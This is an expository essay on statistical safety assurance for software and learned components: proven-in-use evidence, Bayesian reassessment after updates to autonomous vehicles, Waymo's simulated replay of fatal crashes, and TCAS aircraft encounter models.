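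The standard's guidance also says that service history will be enough by itself only in rare cases. *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019) lists prior experience as one source of evidence for a safety claim, along with the design, the development process, testing and formal analysis (mathematical proof about the program). These sources can cover one another's gaps. For example, service history gives strong evidence about ordinary operation, while an analysis of the range of each variable covers values that have never occurred in service.

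The Inquiry Board believed that the Ariane programme had treated software as correct until someone showed it to be at fault. It argued that engineers should instead assume software is faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct. This is the better rule for software that can destroy a rocket, although engineers can rarely satisfy it completely because of the limits on testing very reliable software.

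### Can learned components qualify?

A learned component is software that learns its behaviour from data, such as a program that detects pedestrians in camera images. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) says conventional safety standards have failed to address the particular characteristics of such software. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report by the international standards bodies, suggests how to adapt the proven-in-use rules. As *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) summarises it, the developer needs documented conditions of use, a dangerous failure rate below the required limit, backed by an effective reporting system, and an analysis showing that any differences between old and new conditions will not introduce dangerous faults.

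The developer can keep the component unchanged by not retraining it, and a large fleet can supply the hours. The failure rate is a greater obstacle. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, wrote that trained models for common classification tasks usually got between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 cases wrong, while level 4 allows at most 1 failure in 10,000 demands. If every error counts as a dangerous failure, even a model that errs once in 1,000 cases has only a 5 percent chance of completing the 3,000 demands without failure needed for level 2, and practically no chance of completing the 30,000 needed for level 3.

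The comparison is somewhat unfair to learned components, because many errors are harmless and a system can combine several images before it acts. Adler and Klaes also explain that the standards apply these numerical targets only to random hardware faults, not to software. They would rather have developers give a complete argument for each system, including its evidence and assumptions, than follow a fixed list of measures for each level.

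Comparing old and new conditions is the hardest part. On Ariane 5, an engineer could have compared one predicted value with the limit of 32,767, but a pedestrian detector has no such limit to look up. It might work less well in low sun, with unfamiliar clothing, or in some combination of the two that its developers have never considered. Its failures are also harder to record, because a detector doesn't raise an exception when it misses a pedestrian.

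*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes adding a separate monitor that checks the learned component against formal specifications as it runs. The monitor is easier to verify than the component, and could serve as the independent safety mechanism that ISO 26262 requires. This seems more promising than waiting for a long record without failures. But Ariane 5's guidance units also detected their own error correctly, and their response destroyed the rocket. Developers therefore have to trigger alarms deliberately to test how the system responds, since months of service without alarms would not test this.

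The 2026 hydrogen study calls the direct use of proven-in-use rules for AI an open question, and relies instead on careful training, testing and monitoring. It adds that the rules apply only to specific products with clearly restricted functions, which suggests that a learned component has the best chance of meeting them when its task is narrow. A camera that checks bottle caps on one production line, under fixed lighting, could build a relevant record within months. If the factory installed the same camera on a second line with different lamps, the hours from the first line would count only after someone had tested whether the lighting affects the camera's performance.

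## What an old record is worth after a software update

The bottle-cap camera keeps the same software while its surroundings change, but a driverless car more often gets new software while driving the same streets. Suppose a fleet has driven 300 million miles with 3 serious failures, or 1 per 100 million miles, and then receives an update. The company could count the whole record towards the new version, or it could start again from zero.

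Counting the whole record is fine if the update changes nothing that affects safety, but it can hide a bad update. If the old software failed 3 times in 300 million miles and the new version fails once per million, the new version will have about 10 failures in its first 10 million miles. The combined record will then be 13 failures in 310 million miles, or 1 per 24 million, which makes the new software look 24 times as safe as it is. Waymo's fleet had a long record when an update led its cars to drive past stopped school buses.

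Discarding the old record after each update wastes evidence, since the sensors, the brakes and much of the code are usually the same. It also makes low failure rates impossible to demonstrate. If a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and changes its software every four weeks, each version drives only 16 million miles. Even with no failures, that distance rules out only rates above about 1 per 5 million miles, by the rule of three.

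### Bayes' rule applied to one update

Suppose the engineers think the new version is 90 percent likely to match the old rate of 1 serious failure per 100 million miles, and 10 percent likely to be worse, at 1 per million. The new version then drives 1 million miles without a failure. A version that matches the old rate has a 99 percent chance of doing this, and the worse version has a 37 percent chance. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the observed result:

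worse: 0.10 × 0.37 = 0.037

as good as before: 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891

The probability that the new version is the worse one is now 0.037 / (0.037 + 0.891), or 4 percent. After 5 million clean miles it is about 0.08 percent.

That is quick only because the worse version was a hundred times as dangerous as the old one. The table repeats the calculation for smaller increases in danger, starting from 10 percent each time.

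| Clean miles with the new version | Worse means 1 per million | 1 per 5 million | 1 per 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.0 percent | 8.4 percent | 9.9 percent |
| 5 million | 0.08 percent | 4.1 percent | 9.6 percent |
| 20 million | Practically 0 | 0.25 percent | 8.3 percent |
| Miles needed to reach 1 percent | 2.4 million | 12.6 million | 240 million |

Mild deterioration is the hardest to rule out. To reduce its probability to 1 percent, the new version has to drive without a failure far enough that a worse version would, on average, have had about 2.4 more failures than the old one. If the update only doubled the failure rate, that takes 240 million miles, or more than a year for this fleet. Even a version as good as the old one would have only a 9 percent chance of driving that far without a failure.

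### Choosing the least favourable prior

The example allowed only two failure rates, but a real updated system could have any rate. To use Bayes' rule in full, an assessor has to say how probable each possible rate is. Hardly anyone can justify such a detailed prior, so analysts often choose a mathematically convenient curve. The choice makes little difference when the data include hundreds of failures, but it can determine the result when they include one or none.

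Conservative Bayesian inference, which researchers at City, University of London, have developed since 2011, requires the assessor to state only a few beliefs that they can defend. Many priors fit those beliefs, and a theorem identifies the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to deaths caused by driverless cars. Their assessor wants to claim that the death rate is no higher than p, the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, and starts with two beliefs:

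- With probability θ, the rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, which in their example is a hundredth of the human rate.
- The rate can't be lower than 1 death in 10^15 miles, because a tyre or an engine can fail even if the software is perfect.

Their main theorem shows that the least favourable prior has only two points. If nobody has died, it puts all of the probability θ exactly at the goal, and the rest just above p. After n miles without a death, the assessor's confidence in the claim is then at least

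θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

This is the same calculation as in the update example, but with the two rates chosen so that clean miles give as little evidence of safety as possible. A very dangerous car would probably have killed someone early on, so clean miles soon rule it out. A car that is only just too dangerous takes many more miles to rule out, so the theorem assumes that every unsafe car is of this kind.

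Setting the confidence to 95 percent and solving for n gives

n ≈ ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

| Belief that the car meets the goal (θ) | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | 69 million |
| 50 percent | 273 million |
| 10 percent | 476 million |

Kalra and Paddock's calculation, which uses no prior, required 275 million miles. An assessor with strong evidence from before the road tests needs a quarter of that, while a sceptical assessor needs nearly twice as many. Neither assessor's prior belief gives any reason to think the car is better than the goal, so no amount of clean driving can support that claim.

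The method requires many more miles after a death, because the least favourable prior then assumes that the good cars are almost perfect and that the death almost certainly came from an unsafe one. With θ at 90 percent, the theorem raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, compared with 435 million in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Much of the increase comes from the assumed minimum death rate of 1 in 10^15 miles. If the minimum were 1 in 10^12, about 0.9 billion miles would be enough. An assessor would therefore have to justify the chosen minimum after a death, even if they had barely thought about it before.

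The method is more practical for less demanding targets. If a farm vehicle is allowed to fail once in 1,000 miles, an assessor who is already 90 percent sure that it fails less than once in 10,000 miles needs fewer than 1,000 miles without a failure. The rule of three would require 3,000.

### How many old miles carry over

For an update, Zhao and colleagues add a third belief, that with probability φ the new version is no worse than the old one. The least favourable prior now has three points.

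| Probability | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| θ + φ − 1 | Exactly meets the goal | Exactly meets the goal |
| 1 − θ | Just too dangerous | Just too dangerous |
| 1 − φ | Almost perfect | Just too dangerous |

Miles the old version drove without incident are evidence against the possibility that both versions are unsafe, but not against the possibility that the old version was excellent and the update made it unsafe. Only miles driven by the new version can rule that out.

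Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, which was just enough to support the claim about it. The next table gives the miles the new version must drive before the assessor can make the same claim at 95 percent confidence. The last row applies the theorem to a belief of 50 percent.

| Belief that the new version is no worse (φ) | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
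| 100 percent | 0 |
| 99 percent | 19 million |
| 80 percent | 170 million |
| 50 percent | About 300 million |

A 1 percent doubt about whether the old record still applies after the update adds 19 million miles to the test requirement. At 80 percent, the old record is worth little, and by the same formula even a far longer one could not reduce the requirement below about 160 million miles.

In the 80 percent row, the new version needs more than the 69 million miles the old version needed, even though the old version had no predecessor's record to draw on. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor was 90 percent sure the old version met a very strict goal, but has no such belief about the new one. If the engineers can justify the same belief about the new version directly, they should use it, and they would again need only 69 million miles.

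A very high φ is also dangerous. If the old version had driven about 93 million miles instead of 69 million, an assessor with φ at 99 percent could make the claim for the new version before it had driven at all. The claim would then depend entirely on the engineers being right about their update.

### When the replacement is "certainly better"

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) studies the same kind of belief for systems that act on demand, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system. In one example, the assessor is 99 percent sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and 90 percent sure that its replacement is no worse. The table gives the highest failure probability the assessor should then expect of the replacement.

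| Tests of the replacement without a failure | Expected failure probability, at worst |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11 percent |
| 10 | 0.51 percent |
| 1,000 | 0.104 percent |
| 10,000 | 0.100 percent |

Before any tests, the worst case includes a replacement that fails every time, but ten successes make that very unlikely. Further successes cannot lower the worst-case chance of failure below 1 in 1,000, because the assessor has never said that the old system might be better than that. If the assessor also thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the old system has no faults, 10,000 tests without a failure lower the figure to about 1 in 27,000. A detailed study of the old system can therefore help the case for the new one.

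Littlewood and colleagues prove that reusing the old system's prior for its replacement is too optimistic once testing begins, even if engineers are certain that the replacement is better. In one of their examples, after 100,000 clean tests, the reused prior gives an expected failure probability of about 9 in a million, while the true worst case is 26 in a million. The old prior includes some very unreliable systems, which clean tests soon rule out. But an improvement might turn one of these into a mediocre system, which can pass tests for much longer.

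### Where the initial belief comes from

The mathematics guarantees a cautious conclusion only if the stated beliefs are justified. Littlewood and colleagues admit that they know of no case in which anyone has put a number on the belief that a new system is no worse than the old. They suggest several sources for it, each with a weakness:

- Programmers who fix a bug are more likely to improve the software than to harm it, so 50 percent should be a cautious figure.
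- Engineers may add a safety check to an otherwise unchanged system. This justifies a much higher figure, though the check could introduce a design fault of its own.
- Formal analysis may show that the new program fails on fewer inputs. The analysis can be wrong, but the past success rate of the analysis tools gives some idea of how often.

The figure for bug fixes is the easiest to defend but too low to be useful. At 50 percent, the new version in the example above needs about 300 million miles, which is more than Kalra and Paddock require for a system with no old record.

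Zhao and colleagues are more hopeful about a simple safety monitor that brakes or stops the car when the main software makes a mistake. Engineers can check such a monitor by conventional methods, then look up how many systems that passed similar checks turned out to be free of dangerous faults. This is a sound way to estimate the chance that a monitor has no such faults when its job is simple, as in a mine. In city traffic, many dangers are too complicated for a simple monitor. An update to the main software can also make an unchanged monitor less effective, because the new version may make mistakes that the monitor is worse at catching.

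A company could also count how many of its past updates made the car worse. It would need 98 harmless updates in a row to be 99 percent sure that the next one would be harmless, according to the formula Littlewood and Strigini used for a run of successful products. But it would first have to know that all 98 were harmless, and it can take hundreds of millions of miles of driving to rule out that any one of them made the car slightly worse.

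A falling failure rate also doesn't show that the latest update is safe. Test drivers take over from driverless cars less often as the software matures, and statistical models can forecast this trend fairly well. Zhao and colleagues recommend using such forecasts to plan road tests but not to make safety decisions. A downward trend can include some harmful updates, and if the latest one is harmful, the forecast will not change until failures appear. The takeover rate also depends on the drivers, who may become less alert as the car improves.

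Reviewers can at least make the doubts explicit. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) offer templates for safety arguments, including one for system changes, in which engineers list the reasons a claim might be false and respond to each. Reviewers can then use the formulas in reverse, as Littlewood and colleagues suggest for checking more optimistic methods. If a company claims that its new version is safe after 19 million miles, a regulator can work out that the claim requires 99 percent confidence in the update and ask for evidence to support that confidence. This is probably the method's best use at present, because nobody has to invent a probability.

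### Staged release

A company can also limit the harm from a wrong belief by giving the update to a few cars first. Suppose the update is the version that fails once per million miles, and the company needs a week after the first failure to withdraw it. If the whole fleet has the update, it drives another 4 million miles in that week and has about four more failures. If only 5 percent of the cars have it, they drive 200,000 miles, with an expected 0.2 failures. In the school bus case, about eight weeks passed between the first violation Waymo's monitoring detected and the completed update.

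Staging doesn't reduce the number of miles needed to show that the update is safe, and a small first group takes longer to drive them. A company could update 5 percent of the cars for five weeks, which gives 1 million miles, then 25 percent for four weeks, which gives another 4 million. If there are no failures, the probability of the worse version falls from 10 percent to 4 percent after the first stage and 0.08 percent after the second. Every car could then have the update after nine weeks, but a version that fails once per 5 million miles would still have a 4 percent probability, so the company would have to keep watching for it. The first group also has to drive on the same kinds of road and in the same conditions as the whole fleet.

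In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) work out how fast a fleet can grow based on its own clean record. They call this bootstrapping confidence. A little initial confidence justifies a small amount of operation, and if that operation goes well, it justifies more. They calculate the chance of completing a limited future period without a mishap, such as an accident caused by the software, rather than a failure rate.

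The assessor states only the probability that the system has no dangerous fault. The theorem then assumes the least favourable fault and gives a "confidence horizon", the amount of future operation that the clean record supports. These results are for 95 percent confidence that no mishap will occur.

| Belief that there is no dangerous fault | Confidence horizon, as a multiple of past operation |
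|---|---|
| 72 percent | 0.5 |
| 82 percent | 1 |
| 92 percent | 5 |
| 95 percent | 100 |

The least favourable fault in the 92 percent row had about a 30 percent chance of causing a mishap already and has an 84 percent chance of causing one before the horizon. A worse fault would probably have caused a mishap by now, and a milder one would do less harm before the horizon.

With a fleet of constant size and a belief of 92 percent, two clean months support another ten. A growing fleet reaches the same amount of operation sooner. If the company adds vehicles at a constant rate from the start, total operation grows with the square of time, and the horizon shrinks from 5 times the past period to √6 − 1 (about 1.45) times.

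In one example from Bishop and colleagues, a company runs 5 vehicles for 2 years in a restricted environment such as a mine. If the fleet stayed at 5, the horizon would be 10 years. If the company starts adding 10 vehicles a month, the horizon drops to about 10 months. Adding 3 a month for the first year and 10 a month after that keeps it above 15 months. Managers can use such calculations to choose a growth rate that leaves enough time to react.

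Under this method, a single mishap removes all confidence in the system, because it proves that the system had a dangerous fault. This is reasonable early on. If a car should have less than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres and has one in its first 100,000, the company should stop. But a large fleet of acceptably safe cars will eventually have accidents, so the method suits road cars only in their early period, though it suits mining vehicles for their whole lives.

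The calculation assumes that the failure probability stays constant, so for road cars, which are updated frequently, it strictly applies only between updates. Bishop and colleagues propose carrying the old record forward when the company can show that a change did not reduce safety. That again depends on a justified belief about the update. In 2022 they had not yet combined their method with the theorems for changed systems.

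### New places and new conditions

The theorem for updates also applies when the software stays the same and the car moves to another city. The assessor must then have some confidence that the new city is no more dangerous for the car than the old one. With the same numbers, an assessor who is 99 percent confident of this needs 19 million clean miles in the new city. Littlewood and colleagues cite the reuse of Ariane 4's guidance unit on Ariane 5 as a case where such a belief was wrong.

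In *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) extended these methods to cars whose changes the assessor expects to be improvements. A 2024 paper by two of them covers cases where the changed car has driven very little, according to Salako and Muhammad (2026) in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*.

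Salako and Muhammad examine what happens when the log doesn't record which kind of failure occurred. Their example is a monitor that can brake for no reason or fail to brake when it should. If the log has no failures, the missing detail makes no difference. After one failure, an analyst who ignores the distinction can conclude that a modest number of failure-free decisions restores confidence. An analyst who accounts for it may need a thousand times as many, or find that no number is enough. Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every possible mix of the two kinds and using the lowest result. Their results apply only between significant updates or changes of environment.

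A long clean run can be misleading if the car stays in easy conditions. When the assessor allows that successive decisions may not be independent, confidence first rises with the number of clean decisions and later falls, because a longer run makes it more plausible that the car has met only easy cases.

*CUBICS (2026)*, a Bayesian model for learned components, handles changed conditions more directly by giving each kind of situation its own failure probability. If a car moves to a rainier city, engineers can see how much evidence they have about its performance in rain. Separating situations this way would also help after an update that affects only some of them. If an update changed how the software handles school buses, most of the freeway record would still be relevant, provided the engineers were right that the change did not affect freeway driving.

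## Re-running recorded crashes and aircraft encounters with a new system

After an update, a fleet may have to drive for years before it encounters enough life-threatening situations to show whether the new version handles them. It is quicker to use replay, which puts the new version into recorded situations in a simulator. Waymo used replay on ten years of fatal car crashes, and aviation engineers have used a more elaborate form of it since the 1980s to test the systems that keep airliners from colliding.

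### Rebuilding the fatal crashes of Chandler

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, started from all 107 fatal crashes between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, the Phoenix suburb that Waymo's early driverless fleet served. They obtained usable records for 92 and excluded one of those because the road had changed too much. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the other 91 from police reports, photographs, witness statements and, where available, data from the vehicles' recorders. The firm's experts did not know that the work was for Waymo or how the reconstructions would be used, so they had no reason to make the crashes easier to avoid.

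In each crash, the initiator is the person who first did something unexpected, such as turning left across oncoming traffic. The responder, if there was one, is the person who then had to react. The study's labels don't assign legal fault. Waymo's software could only replace people driving cars or other light vehicles without trailers, which ruled out 56 of the 166 roles, mostly motorcyclists and pedestrians. The study excluded another 19 because the speed limit was above 45 miles per hour or Waymo's map did not cover the manoeuvre. That left 52 initiators and 39 responders in 72 of the original 107 crashes.

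The timing of each simulation needed care. Suppose a driver was doing 65 miles per hour in a 45 zone and hit a car that turned across his path. If Waymo's software, which keeps to the speed limit, took control 100 metres before the point of impact, it would get there 1.5 seconds later than he did. The turning car might already be gone, and the software would then avoid the crash without having detected the car.

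Scanlon and colleagues therefore worked out how the software would approach on an empty road. They chose a starting point from which the two vehicles would collide if neither reacted, far enough back that the other vehicle was out of sensor range. They then let the software detect the other vehicle and respond normally. Where the original driver had run a red light, they set the timing as if the light were green, then ran the simulation with the light red.

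### What the software avoided

| Role taken by the software | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | Crash unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 (100 percent) | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 (82 percent) | 4 (10 percent) | 3 (8 percent) |

The original drivers who initiated the crashes had run red lights, drifted out of their lanes or turned left into gaps that were too short. Software that stops at red lights and stays in its lane avoids most such crashes almost by definition, so the perfect score for initiators is less impressive than it looks. The result is useful for estimating how many deaths begin with errors of this kind, but it does not show what errors the software itself makes.

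The responder role is a harder test. The software avoided 32 crashes, 20 of them without having to brake hard or swerve, often because it had slowed down early. In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit it from behind, as in many of Waymo's remaining crashes on real roads. In all four crashes that became less severe, someone turned left across the software's path. In the least improved, the software hit the other vehicle at 35 miles per hour instead of 43, and the estimated risk of a serious injury fell from 48 to 37 percent. In the most improved, the speed fell from 39 to 13 miles per hour and the risk from 11 to 0.7 percent.

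With only 39 cases, the 95 percent interval around the 82 percent figure runs from roughly 66 to 92 percent. That interval assumes accurate reconstructions, but police files rarely describe the surrounding traffic, so the simulated streets were mostly empty. A lorry that blocked someone's view in the original crash, for example, would be missing. Scanlon and colleagues ran each simulation five times and counted the worst outcome, but they varied little within a scene apart from uncertain traffic-light timings. They accept that slightly different speeds or positions could have turned some avoided crashes into collisions, and some collisions into avoided crashes. The percentages also apply to software from February 2021, which Waymo has long since replaced.

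### Comparison with an attentive driver

Drivers in fatal crashes are a low standard to compare against. According to the police, many of those in Chandler were impaired, and a different driver would have avoided some of the crashes too. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter benchmark, a modelled driver who is sober and always watching the danger. Scanlon and colleagues had already released the same figures in 2022.

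The modelled driver's reaction time depends on how quickly the signs of danger build up, a relationship based on recordings of real drivers in crashes and near-crashes. The modelled driver then brakes hard, with or without swerving. The comparison covers only the 16 crashes in which Waymo's software had to brake hard or swerve. The software avoided 12 of them and the modelled driver avoided 10. Estimated serious-injury risk fell by 93 percent with the software and by 84 percent with the modelled driver.

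A difference of two crashes is weak evidence. If the software and the modelled driver were equally good and their results differed in only two cases, there would be a one-in-four chance that both cases favoured the software. The injury estimates are more consistent, because the software had the lower risk in all six crashes that the modelled driver failed to avoid. In three of those six, the modelled driver had not begun to brake or swerve before the impact. But all six were left turns across the car's path, so they provide little evidence about other dangers.

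A more basic limitation is that the modelled driver takes over from Waymo's software only when the danger appears, at the speed and position the software has chosen. A poor decision by the software before that moment handicaps both equally, so the comparison doesn't reveal it. In one of the six crashes, the modelled driver did slightly worse than the original human, who had been driving just below the speed limit, while the software had been driving at the limit.

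*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes the same problem in Waymo's wider testing programme, which has over 13,000 scenarios, nearly half of them with a pedestrian or cyclist. One new software release slowed down where the previous one had driven on, and it had more simulated collisions. Measured against the modelled driver, the difference between the releases was only one collision, because the software change also affected when the modelled driver began to react. An engineer who looked only at that comparison could have missed most of the increase, so the total number of collisions matters too.

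### When the other drivers would have reacted

Everyone in a recording was reacting to what the original car did. If the new system brakes where the old one kept going, the recorded driver behind it will still drive as if it had not braked.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 15 metres per second (34 miles per hour), one 15 metres behind the other. Neither brakes in the recording, but in the replay the front car's new software detects a child near the kerb and brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The table gives the outcome for different assumptions about the driver behind, who brakes at 6 metres per second squared after reacting.

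| Driver behind | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Follows the recording and never brakes | Hits the front car after 2.7 seconds, 11 metres per second faster than it |
| Reacts after 1.5 seconds | Stops 1.9 metres short |
| Reacts after 2 seconds | Hits the front car after 3 seconds, 6 metres per second faster than it |

Replaying the fixed recording produces a crash that an alert driver would have prevented. But a simulator in which every driver is alert would miss crashes that real drivers cause. In this scene, whether there is a crash depends on whether the driver reacts within about 1.6 seconds, so the engineer should run it with the full range of human reaction times and report how often it ends in a crash.

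The way engineers re-run an encounter can affect published crash figures. When a test driver takes control of a Waymo car, engineers later simulate what the software would have done. According to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), they first simulate the Waymo car and check whether it overlaps with the recorded position of anyone else. If the car behind appears to drive through it, they also simulate that driver's response. Over 6.1 million miles in 2019, Waymo counted 47 collisions and minor contacts, 29 of which happened only in simulation.

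A fixed recording can also make the new system look better than it is. If the other driver swerved to avoid the original car, the replay will include the swerve even if the new car did nothing to prompt it. In the Chandler simulations, Scanlon and colleagues removed such manoeuvres and had the other party continue as if nobody were in the way. This is usually a cautious choice, because real drivers often brake before a crash. However, the simulations still leave out people who misread what an automated car is about to do. Some of the original left turns might also never have happened if the oncoming driver had not been speeding, so the simulations can't show how often Waymo's cars would face such turns.

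Simulating reactions requires a model of human behaviour, which can itself be wrong. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) calls Waymo's model an active area of research. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, a program that generates new crash scenarios from data on real crashes. In real crashes, the other driver tends to brake harder as the collision approaches, and CrashSim reproduces this. Two rival generators mostly had the other driver accelerate into the conflict. Those scenarios are a demanding test, but a crash rate based on them would poorly predict the rate on ordinary roads.

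### The situations people handled well

Crash records cover situations in which people failed. They omit the far larger number that people handled safely, and an autonomous system could fail in some of those.

Suppose human drivers in a city meet a million risky situations a year and crash in 100 of them. Engineers replay the 100 crashes with a new system, which avoids 90. In the other 999,900 situations, however, it crashes once in every 5,000, perhaps because it sometimes mistakes a shadow for an obstacle and brakes in front of traffic. Its yearly total is

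100 × 0.1 + 999,900 × 1/5,000 = 10 + 200 = 210

The system avoids 90 percent of the recorded crashes but has more than twice as many crashes in total. To match the human drivers, it would have to crash in no more than about 1 in 11,000 of the situations that they handled safely. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 33,000 of those situations without a crash, and the crash file contains none of them.

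The Chandler file has such gaps. The road was dry in every crash for which its condition was recorded, so the replay could not have revealed problems with flooded streets. Scanlon and colleagues say that an automated car may fail in ways that people don't, and that Waymo looks for such failures by other means, including re-simulating ordinary driving logs. Ordinary logs are better for finding these failures, provided they include enough of the situations people find easy. Only actual driving can confirm the total crash rate.

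### From radar tracks to new encounters

Collisions between aircraft are so rare that engineers have hardly any to replay, but radar records large numbers of aircraft passing near each other. Engineers use these recordings to test the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). TCAS picks up the transponder signals of nearby aircraft and, if one comes too close, tells the pilot to climb, descend or change vertical speed.

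Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) explain in *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System* that with unlimited radar data, engineers could simply replay past encounters. Because the data are limited, the researchers, at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, built an encounter model, which is a statistical description of how aircraft move when they come close to each other. A computer can use the model to generate new encounters.

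1. Software combines the data from about 130 American radars into tracks and picks out pairs of aircraft that came close enough for TCAS to matter.
2. It describes each track by variables such as altitude, type of airspace, speed, turn rate and rate of climb.
3. It counts how often one state follows another. If 1,000 aircraft were climbing at a certain rate in a certain kind of airspace, and 900 of them were still doing so at the next time step, the model gives that a probability of 0.9.
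4. A statistical score determines which variables depend on which. In the model for aircraft without air traffic control, treating all variables as unrelated requires only 16 numbers but loses important patterns. Linking everything requires over 7.6 million, more than the data could support. The best-scoring version has 9,296.
5. The computer draws a starting position and then one change after another from these probabilities. The result is an encounter that never happened but resembles those that did.

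A model from the 1980s used 12 radar sites and 1,683 encounters, and covered only vertical movement. Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, used a Lincoln model based on nine months of data, covering more than 24 million flight hours and 393,077 encounters. The Lincoln model covers encounters in which air traffic control is guiding at least one of the aircraft. Its simulated aircraft can turn or change their climb several times, as real ones do, while older models allowed only one manoeuvre in each direction.

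### The risk ratio

Engineers count a near mid-air collision when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They run the same set of encounters with and without the system, and calculate

risk ratio = probability of a near-collision with the system / probability without it

A ratio of 5 percent means the system removes 95 percent of the risk. Most generated encounters would end safely without TCAS, so the numerator also includes near-collisions that TCAS causes by sending an aircraft the wrong way. If 100 encounters would have been near-collisions without TCAS, and TCAS fails to prevent one of them but causes another in an encounter that would have ended safely, the ratio is 2 percent. A replay of past collisions would have found only the near-collision that TCAS failed to prevent.

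Espindle and colleagues generated 500,000 encounters to compare TCAS version 7.0 with its successor, 7.1.

| Situation | Version 7.0 | Version 7.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft have TCAS and both pilots respond | 1.61 percent | 1.59 percent |
| Both have TCAS but one pilot doesn't respond | 9.85 percent | 9.61 percent |
| Only one aircraft has TCAS | 12.45 percent | 12.29 percent |

A pilot who ignores a TCAS instruction makes a near-collision six times as likely, a much larger effect than that of the software version. Without TCAS, about 0.3 percent of encounters end in a near-collision, or 1,500 out of 500,000. With TCAS and two responsive pilots, about 24 would remain, and the two versions would differ by less than one. Plain random sampling could hardly detect such a small difference, so Espindle and colleagues used importance sampling, which generates the informative encounters more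 often and gives each a smaller weight to compensate. The new version increased the vertical distance between the aircraft in 91 percent of the encounters where it changed that distance.

The small average gain hides a serious fault in the old version, 7.0, which sometimes failed to reverse its instruction, for example from climb to descend, when an encounter developed badly. European engineers discovered this through modelling in early 2000, but the correction was still under study in 2009. Investigators believe the fault contributed to a near-collision over Japan in January 2001 and to the collision of two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany, in July 2002. FlightGlobal reported an analysis that put the risk from this and another weakness of version 7.0 at the equivalent of one mid-air collision over Europe every three years, more than 25 times the tolerable rate.

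Engineers found another weakness in TCAS by watching pilots. When it gave the spoken instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", unexpectedly many pilots did the opposite of what was intended, for instance by climbing faster instead of more slowly. Version 7.1 replaced the instruction with "Level off, level off". A simulation in which every pilot obeys correctly would not have exposed the confusing wording.

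### What the model adds to replay, and what it leaves out

Engineers can use an encounter model to test millions of combinations that radar has not recorded, in realistic proportions. But the model reproduces only the features its designers included. The Lincoln model used for version 7.1 generates aircraft in pairs, so it could not be used to test some people's worry that a pilot who levelled off to avoid one aircraft might come into conflict with a third.

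Espindle and colleagues used replay to check this. They took 518 recorded encounters near Boston in which TCAS had told a pilot to adjust vertical speed, and tried to reproduce them with the surrounding traffic. They reproduced only about a quarter. In those, the new instruction increased the distance between the aircraft and caused no new alerts with a third aircraft. This is reassuring, but the encounters they could not reproduce may have been the more complicated ones.

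A recorded track can also include the effects of TCAS itself. If an aircraft climbed because TCAS told its pilot to, engineers must remove that climb before simulating the encounter without TCAS. Otherwise the simulation will understate the risk without TCAS, and the calculated risk ratio will be worse than it should be.

A risk ratio also applies only to the kind of traffic used to build the model. Aircraft had an encounter every 61 flight hours in the American data and every 432 hours in the European data. But 60 to 75 percent of the American aircraft were flying level during encounters, compared with 35 to 55 percent in Europe. TCAS has more trouble with an aircraft that is climbing or descending, so the same software had lower risk ratios in the United States.

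The risk of a near-collision per flight hour is the encounter rate, times the chance that an encounter becomes a near-collision without TCAS, times the risk ratio. The product of the first two is about 7.6 times as high in the United States as in Europe. With the American risk ratio at 1.59 percent, the European ratio would have to be about 12 percent for the two regions to be equally dangerous. A regulator who compared regions by risk ratio alone could therefore mistake the more dangerous one for the safer one.

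Engineers can also use the model to design a system. They took over a decade to develop the rules of TCAS, largely by trial and revision. Kochenderfer and colleagues described an experimental alternative in which a solver computes the best instructions from a Markov decision process, weighing the risk of collision against unnecessary changes of course. This approach led to ACAS X, a family of systems intended to succeed TCAS. The model's accuracy matters more with this approach, because engineers who design and test a system with the same model won't notice the model's errors. An independent set of recorded encounters is a better final test.

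Drones are hard to model from past traffic. In 2008, Kochenderfer and colleagues had too few flights to describe even the Global Hawk, a large military drone, so they proposed a hypothetical model based on test flights, the aircraft's performance and its expected routes. Airspace Encounter Models' *Technical Documentation* says that the models of conventional aircraft are trained on recorded flight data, and names a drone model as the exception. *Representative Small UAS Trajectories for Encounter Modeling* (Weinert, Edwards and colleagues, 2020) describes flight models for small drones that draw on open-source data. A 2023 plan by Airspace Encounter Models extends the work to drones and air taxis near the busiest airports.

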